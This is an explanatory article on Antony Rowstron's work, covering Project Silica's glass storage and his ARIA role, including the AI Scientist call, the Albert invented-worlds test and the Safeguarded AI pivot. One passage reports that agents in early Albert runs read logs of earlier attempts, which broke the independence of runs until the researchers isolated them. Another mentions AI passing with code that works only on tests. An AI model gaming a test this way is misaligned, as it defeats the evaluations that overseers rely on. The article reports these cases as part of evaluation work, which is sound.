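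### How Silica works

Silica stores data in square glass platters about the size of a DVD. A laser writes the data with pulses on the scale of a femtosecond (a millionth of a billionth of a second). The pulses permanently change the glass at a tiny point, called a voxel. In fused silica, a very pure glass, a voxel affects light differently depending on the light's polarisation, the direction in which it vibrates. The laser's polarisation sets the direction of the voxel, and this direction represents the data. The laser fills the glass with hundreds of layers of voxels, starting with the deepest.

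A microscope reads the voxels with polarised light, which is too weak to change the glass. Each image covers a sector of over 100,000 voxels. The microscope photographs a stack of sectors, called a track, in one sweep through the glass, and most small files fit in a single track.

The images are hard to decode because neighbouring voxels interfere with each other and other layers scatter light. A neural network takes the images of a sector and calculates the probability of each possible value for every voxel. An error-correcting code then uses these probabilities to recover the data. Anderson and colleagues found this more accurate than traditional signal processing. Because they built the hardware themselves, they could make practically unlimited training data.

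About one sector in a thousand was unreadable in the prototype, so Silica adds roughly 8% of spare sectors to each track. The calculated chance of losing a track is then below $10^{-24}$, provided sectors fail independently. A further 2% or so protects against failures that affect many sectors together. Silica also reads back every new platter before it deletes the original copy of the data. The readers do this when they would otherwise be idle, and stop when a customer wants a file.

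Finished platters stand on shelves like books and need no power or cooling. Battery-powered robots called shuttles fetch them. A shuttle rolls along two horizontal rails, gripping both. To climb, it lets go of one rail, swings around the other and grips a new one, which takes about 3 seconds. Shuttles can't put a written platter back into the writer, so even someone who hacked the library could not overwrite its data.

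### How fast the library would be

Anderson and colleagues timed the movements of a prototype library, then used the timings to simulate full libraries with real read requests. Each simulated library had 20 readers and, in most tests, 20 shuttles. The goal was to deliver files within 15 hours, as existing archive services do. They measured how long it took to complete 99.9% of requests, so the results reflect the slowest ones.

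At a typical time this took 48 minutes. In the 12 hours with the most requests, it took just under 3 hours with readers running at 60 megabytes a second. Faster readers barely reduced that time, but adding shuttles cut it from 10 hours with eight to 1 hour 20 minutes with 40.

Shuttles can block each other, so each normally stays in its own part of the library. When they could go anywhere, the busy period took 5 hours instead of 2.8. Separate areas work badly if most requests are for platters in the same few places, and in one such test the time rose to over 21 hours. Letting shuttles from quiet areas help in busy ones cut it to 11.5 hours.

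The hardest test combined heavy demand for large files with a tenth of the platters unavailable. To make up for each unavailable platter, the library has to read 16 others. Retrieval took about 15 hours, right at the limit, and 35 hours with readers half as fast.

These results are good enough for an archive, but they come from a simulation that left out decoding time. The prototype readers also couldn't load platters automatically, so the simulation used an assumed loading time of one second. The production hardware was not fully working in 2023. Anderson, Aranas and colleagues published a journal version of *Project Silica* in 2025, describing the same system.

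### The 2026 results

Rowstron is a co-author of the team's latest paper, published in *Nature* after he had left Microsoft. *Laser writing in glass for dense, fast and efficient archival data storage* (Allison, Anderson and colleagues, 2026) describes storing data in fused silica and in borosilicate, the cheaper glass used in oven doors. Both platters were 12 centimetres square and 2 millimetres thick.

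| | Fused silica | Borosilicate |
|---|---|---|
| Layers | 301 | 258 |
| Density (gigabits per cubic millimetre) | 1.59 | 0.678 |
| Usable capacity (terabytes) | 4.84 | 2.02 |
| Writing speed with one beam (megabits a second) | 25.6 | 18.4 |
| Time to fill a platter with one beam | 17.5 days | 10 days |

The writing speeds depend on the laser, which makes 10 million voxels a second. A voxel in fused silica can point in eight directions, which would give 3 bits, but error correction reduces this to about 2.56. The laser therefore writes 25.6 megabits, or 3.2 megabytes, a second, about 14 times the speed Southampton reported in 2021.

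Borosilicate needs a different kind of voxel, which slows light equally whatever its polarisation. The energy of the pulse sets how much the voxel slows light, and four levels represent the data. These voxels hold less data, but the writer is simpler and the reader needs one camera instead of three or four. The loss of capacity may not matter much, since Black (2026) said in the talk *Project Silica* that a platter needs to hold at least 1 terabyte and gains very little from holding more. Tom's Hardware reported that Microsoft had earlier advertised 7 terabytes per platter, which even the fused silica result did not reach.

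To estimate how long the data would last, the team heated borosilicate platters to between 440 and 500 °C and measured how quickly the voxels faded. From this they calculated that the data would last more than 10,000 years even at 290 °C. The estimate extrapolates a long way from a short experiment and accounts only for heat. The platters could still break or corrode.

### The cost of writing

Silica's main weakness is its slow writing speed. Using four beams at once, the team wrote to borosilicate at 65.9 megabits a second, or about 8 megabytes a second. At that rate, filling a 2-terabyte platter would take nearly three days. A modern tape drive transfers about 360 megabytes a second. The team's heat calculations suggest that 16 or more beams would be possible, but even 16 would write at under 40 megabytes a second.

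A data centre could use more lasers, but femtosecond lasers are expensive and already account for most of the system's cost. Anderson and colleagues claimed that Silica would be much cheaper than tape overall. Their supporting table gives no prices, only ratings of low, medium or high for each cost, and it rates writing as more expensive with Silica. They expected lasers to become cheaper as more people used Silica.

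David Rosenthal, who writes about digital preservation, doubts this in *Microsoft's Project Silica* (2026), on DSHR's Blog. He thinks lasers will only get much cheaper if there is a large market for them, and archives are too small a market. Tape sales came to about $0.5 billion in 2021, compared with $28 billion for hard disks. Only the big cloud companies would buy systems like Silica, and they would hesitate to trust their archives to a competitor's technology. Rosenthal admires the research and rates Silica's chances above those of its rivals, but predicts that it will fail commercially. His case against Silica may be stronger than he thinks, because he credits the team with writing hundreds of megabytes a second, far above the speeds in the *Nature* paper.

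Microsoft has not announced a product. Black said the research ended in 2025 and that the laser was the only remaining obstacle to commercial use. In *Project Silica's advances in glass storage technology*, Microsoft Research says only that it is still considering what it learned. The project's demonstrations included a copy of Warner Bros.' *Superman* stored on glass.

### Other projects in Rowstron's team

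The team also worked on computers that calculate with light. The first, the Analog Iterative Machine, solved optimisation problems and led to the Analog Optical Computer.

In 2022 Rowstron expanded the team's work beyond optics by forming a group to develop robots that could maintain a data centre. Silica's shuttles had revived his interest in robots, which went back to RoboCup. The robots handle network cables and the transceivers that connect them, which is difficult because the cables are crowded together.

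His last papers at Microsoft include a 2025 proposal for Managed-Retention Memory, a new class of memory for AI. Judging by its name, the system would manage how long the memory keeps data, whereas Silica was meant to keep data for thousands of years.

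## Chief Technology Officer at ARIA: AI Scientists and Safeguarded AI

ARIA, which Rowstron joined in June 2025, pays universities, companies and individuals to do research that may well fail. Each Programme Director designs and runs a programme, and can stop projects or move money when something isn't working. According to ARIA's *Annual Report and Accounts 2025–26* (2026), the agency had 86 staff and 15 programmes at the end of March 2026 and had committed over £500 million. Rowstron called ARIA the non-defence counterpart of DARPA, the US military's research agency, in *On AI Scientists with ARIA’s Antony Rowstron and Aayush Chadha*, a November 2025 interview with the newsletter Decoding Science.

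ARIA's advertisement for Rowstron's post, *Chief Technology Officer*, offered a three-year term, a seat on the board and a separate budget. The new officer would mentor Programme Directors, challenge their thinking and recruit technical staff, and would have no administrative duties. Rowstron told Decoding Science that he also had to help ARIA make good use of AI in its own work and in the research it funds.

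This became his main job. By July 2026, when ARIA presented its annual report to Parliament, he had moved from Chief Technology Officer to Chief AI Scientist. The title can be confusing because ARIA also uses "AI Scientist" to mean an AI system that does research. The agency was creating a new post, Chief Science and Technology Officer, which seems to take over some of his earlier duties.

### The AI Scientist call

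ARIA uses the term "AI Scientist" for a system that forms a hypothesis, designs an experiment, runs it in an automated laboratory, interprets the results and uses them to plan the next experiment. AlphaFold, by comparison, predicts protein structures, and people do the rest of the research.

In October 2025 ARIA invited teams with working AI Scientist systems to apply for funding. Rowstron (2025), in *Why we’re exploring AI Scientists*, wrote that there was a lot of hype and that he wasn't sure what the systems could really do. Each team therefore had to propose two problems, one it was confident its system could solve and one it expected the system to struggle with. Teams would have nine months to work on both.

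Asking applicants for a hard problem is a good way to make them more candid, because they have to say where they think their system's limits are. But the teams work on different problems, so the results won't show which system is best.

Rowstron particularly wanted to know whether a system could work out why an experiment had failed and design a better one. He also hoped AI Scientists could help with reproducibility. Biologists often repeat an experiment and get a different result, either because the cells vary or because the conditions differed in a way nobody recorded. An automated system that logs every variable would make it easier to tell which.

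Some of the suggested problems came from ARIA's own programmes. One was to deliver nucleic acids, such as DNA, into mitochondria, the parts of a cell that supply its energy. Biologists have worked on this for decades. Aayush Chadha, who works across several ARIA programmes, told Decoding Science that a useful system would have to combine knowledge of mitochondrial membranes with knowledge of nanoparticle design. Rowstron said most of the applications were much narrower than that.

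ARIA had planned to fund five or six teams. ARIA's *AI in Science* reports that the agency received 245 applications, more than for any earlier call, and doubled the budget from £3 million to £6 million. This paid for 12 projects. Researchers at the University of Liverpool are trying to give a mobile laboratory robot a better "brain". Edison Scientific and University College London are studying why lysosomes, which break down waste in cells, fail with age. Other teams are working on cancer vaccines, batteries and materials for displays.

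Rowstron told Decoding Science that ARIA would not publish detailed results for each team, only a general account of what the systems could do and where they fell short. In November 2026 ARIA's *AI in Science* page did not list such an account. Nine-month projects that began early in the year would have finished only that autumn, so this isn't a long delay. Without the account, little is publicly known about the hard problems, which were the most informative part of the exercise.

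### Albert and the invented worlds

Rowstron and Chadha also built their own AI Scientist, Albert. ARIA's *Stress-testing AI Scientists in parallel universes* (2026) credits them jointly and does not specify who did which parts.

Rowstron and Chadha wanted to know whether a language model could discover rules it had never come across. Sceptics argue that a model can only repeat or slightly rearrange its training data. An ordinary science exam can't settle this, because the model may remember the answers. The pair therefore invented worlds with their own scientific laws, as ARIA's *Can an AI Scientist really discover knowledge?* (2026) describes.

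Albert is not a new model. It is a program that gives an existing model five roles:

- The Explorer tries out the instruments and makes some first observations. It runs only once.
- The Theorist reads the results so far and proposes several hypotheses, some riskier than others, with experiments to test them.
- The Director chooses the most useful hypothesis to test next, or decides that the theory is complete and submits it.
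- The Technician carries out the chosen experiment and must not change the plan.
- The Chronicler summarises old records when they are getting too long for the model to read at once.

After the Explorer finishes, the other roles repeat until the Director submits a theory. If the Director hasn't submitted one after 24 hours, it must submit the best theory so far.

There are five simulated worlds, for chemistry, ecology, genetics, physics and causal relationships. Each has three to six instruments and about five hidden rules, which are unlike those on Earth. ARIA keeps the details secret so that they don't end up in the training data of future models.

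By June 2026 Rowstron and Chadha had tested Google and OpenAI models from Gemini 2.5 Pro to GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash. Scores had risen considerably over the previous six months but varied a lot between worlds. GPT-5.5 found all five chemistry rules, while Gemini 3.5 Flash found only two. In the causal world, Gemini 3.5 Flash found every relationship and GPT-5.5 missed one. Neither found more than three of the five rules in any of the ecology, genetics or physics worlds, and those worlds had some rules that no model found.

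The causal result is interesting because Rowstron had written seven months earlier that AI systems could struggle with genuine causal reasoning. But Albert's causal world is far simpler than a living cell, and Albert could observe everything in it.

### Does extra software help?

Rowstron and Chadha used a separate task to compare ways of building Albert. Albert had to mix 40 base compounds into an alloy that maximized a property such as hardness. The best possible alloy was worth 100 points. The compounds interacted in unexpected ways and every experiment reduced the score, so Albert also had to decide when to stop.

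In the simplest version, the model could only use the instruments directly. A second version let it write and run its own programs, a third let it save general advice for later runs, and a fourth allowed both. Rowstron and Chadha ran each version 50 times with each of four models.

ARIA reports that the additions brought surprisingly little benefit, even though writing and running a program cost no more than one experiment. Sometimes the model wrote a short program that helped it find a good alloy. In other runs it spent most of its time debugging, which made the running time much harder to predict. Saved advice could also be out of date.

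The fifty runs are fairly solid evidence, but only for one task. Rowstron and Chadha also had not settled on the simplest design. They wrote that using instruments directly seemed to make some models' results worse and more variable, and asked whether other researchers had seen the same.

### Weaknesses in the test

The evidence from the invented worlds is weaker because Albert's score for each world is the best of only three runs. A model that finds every rule in 30% of its runs has a $1 - 0.7^3$, or about 66%, chance of doing so at least once in three runs, so it would usually get full marks. The method also favours erratic models. A model that finds one rule, then one, then four scores higher than one that finds three every time, although a scientist who didn't know the answer might well prefer the steadier model.

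Wrong rules don't lower the score, so a model could submit five correct rules and ten false ones and still get full marks. Vague guesses don't help, because partly correct rules don't count, but a real researcher would still have to find out which of the 15 rules were true.

GPT and Gemini models also marked the results, and may have given higher scores to models from their own family. This probably had little effect, because ARIA found that each run got the same score whichever model marked it, and people checked many of the results. Comparing a theory with a known list of rules is also easier than judging an open-ended answer.

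In early runs, some agents tried to read the logs of previous attempts instead of working out the rules from new experiments. Rowstron and Chadha considered this sensible, since old logs are useful evidence. But it meant the runs were no longer independent, so they isolated each run and restricted its memory.

Keeping the worlds secret protects the test but makes it hard for anyone else to check. Rowstron and Chadha also worried that worlds created with help from AI models may have rules that are easy for models. They reported no human scores, so it's difficult to say how hard the worlds are.

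Despite these problems, GPT-5.5's chemistry result is good evidence against the claim that models can only recall familiar rules. Rowstron and Chadha left open the harder question of whether a model can come up with a new kind of concept.

### Stopping part of Safeguarded AI

The speed of AI progress had already led ARIA to change its Safeguarded AI programme in November 2025. David "davidad" Dalrymple, the Programme Director, was developing a toolkit for mathematical assurance, meaning proofs that a system will behave as it should. ARIA also planned to fund a dedicated team for machine-learning research, so that specialised AI systems could use the toolkit. The application deadline for the second phase of that research was close.

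In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple writes that every frontier model of the previous 12 months had been more capable than he expected. Results from tests by METR, a non-profit that measures AI capabilities, had also exceeded his expectations. He now thought that general-purpose models would soon have many of the abilities he needed, whether or not ARIA funded their development, and that he would probably not select any of the applicants.

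Dalrymple hadn't considered that ARIA could abandon the selection so late. When he mentioned his doubts to Rowstron and the programme's technical specialist, Rowstron asked, "What if we just stop it right now?" Dalrymple quickly agreed, and Ilan Gur, then ARIA's chief executive, approved.

Dalrymple therefore made the technical judgement, and Rowstron saw that ARIA could act on it immediately instead of finishing a competition that would probably have no winner. The job ARIA had advertised included challenging Programme Directors in this way.

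ARIA cancelled only the second phase of the programme's machine-learning work. Dalrymple instead expanded the toolkit, which he had intended for systems that control physical equipment. It would now also cover software, computer hardware and groups of AI agents. His leading idea for a first demonstration was a firewall to protect the internet connections of power grids, water systems and air traffic control.

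Engineers usually test a firewall by sending it sample network traffic, but a formal proof covers every possible case, and a small trusted program checks the proof. This makes it harder for an AI system to pass with code that works only on the tests, although people still have to specify correctly what the firewall should do.

Dalrymple planned to make the toolkit open source, and expected AI companies to use it to train their models. If he is right about those models, the new plan is cheaper than building specialised AI, but it leaves ARIA more dependent on the companies. On its *Insights* page, ARIA announces £22 million for eight new Safeguarded AI projects, which will test whether AI can help to prove that real software and hardware are secure.

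### Rowstron's views on AI

Soon after joining ARIA, Rowstron said in *Maximising impact and new frontiers* (August 2025) that the agency could be the first funder to have AI agents as Programme Directors, working alongside the human ones. He didn't explain who would be accountable for the public money they spent. ARIA's stated plans are more modest and involve exploring AI tools that suggest research directions, evaluate proposals and look for blind spots. ARIA spends about £10 million a year on AI in science.

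Rowstron told Decoding Science that most laboratories are fragile, rely on people being there at odd hours, and have instruments that produce results for people to read. He had heard of students staying until four in the morning to record the growth of bacteria. AI Scientists would need laboratories that run reliably all day and night, an idea he takes from his work on cloud computing and automated optical experiments at Microsoft. In such a laboratory, the students would go home at five in the afternoon and the equipment would keep running. He would also like to put biology, chemistry and materials instruments in the same place, so that people and AI systems could try unusual combinations.

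His emphasis on laboratories makes sense if AI can produce hypotheses faster than anyone can test them. It may also explain his interest in hallucinations, the false statements that language models generate, since an odd idea does little harm if a laboratory can test it cheaply. In the Foresight Institute's undated podcast *What happens when you let an AI run a science lab*, he discussed whether hallucinations could be useful for discovery.

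When Decoding Science asked whether AI Scientists might make research less creative, Rowstron said ARIA could insist on human oversight "where it matters" and support varied approaches. He did not say which decisions should stay with people. His answer was about the health of science, not about people losing control of AI. He does not discuss catastrophic AI risk in any of these posts and interviews, and his question to Dalrymple doesn't show his view of it.

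### AI as an assistant for at least a decade

In the same interview, Rowstron predicted that AI would assist human scientists, not replace them, for at least the next ten years. He compared AI in science to self-driving cars, where development programmes began in the early 2000s but robotaxis were still operating in only a few cities.

A month earlier, Rowstron had made a comparison with coding tools that suggests the opposite. He said these tools had gone from being useful assistants to designing whole systems faster than most people expected. A 20-year-old engineer could use them to do in hours what had taken experienced teams days when Rowstron was building distributed systems at Microsoft. Which comparison is better probably depends on the kind of research. A coding tool can often test its work in seconds without special equipment, while an experiment on cells needs a laboratory and may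 take weeks.

Laboratory results from autumn 2026 are consistent with his forecast. Oxford's cancer vaccine project, which appears to continue one of the 12 that ARIA funded, uses AI to choose targets for personalised vaccines. These vaccines direct a patient's immune system against fragments of the tumour. Existing tools can help predict whether a fragment will bind to the molecule that displays it to immune cells, but even a fragment that binds strongly doesn't always trigger an immune response.

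According to Xinhua's *AI offers new route to cancer vaccines, but hurdles remain* (2026), early laboratory tests suggested that targets chosen by AI could trigger measurable immune responses. The tests did not show that the vaccines control cancer or help patients live longer. Oncologists guide the work, and the team plans a Phase I trial to check whether the vaccines are safe and produce the intended response in patients. ARIA has given the project another £8 million, more than it originally spent on all 12 projects.

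A second cancer project gives AI a similar role. In *Cancer Grand Challenges launches AI research project*, Pinching (2026) reported in November that three research teams would begin testing an AI "co-scientist" that searches the literature, analyses data and suggests hypotheses. Cancer Research UK is funding this work, also with £8 million, but it has only just begun.

Scientists are still in charge of both projects, but a year is too short to test a ten-year forecast. Rowstron's prediction is also more likely to hold in cancer research, because trials in patients take years however good the AI is. It seems much less likely to hold for research that needs neither patients nor a laboratory.
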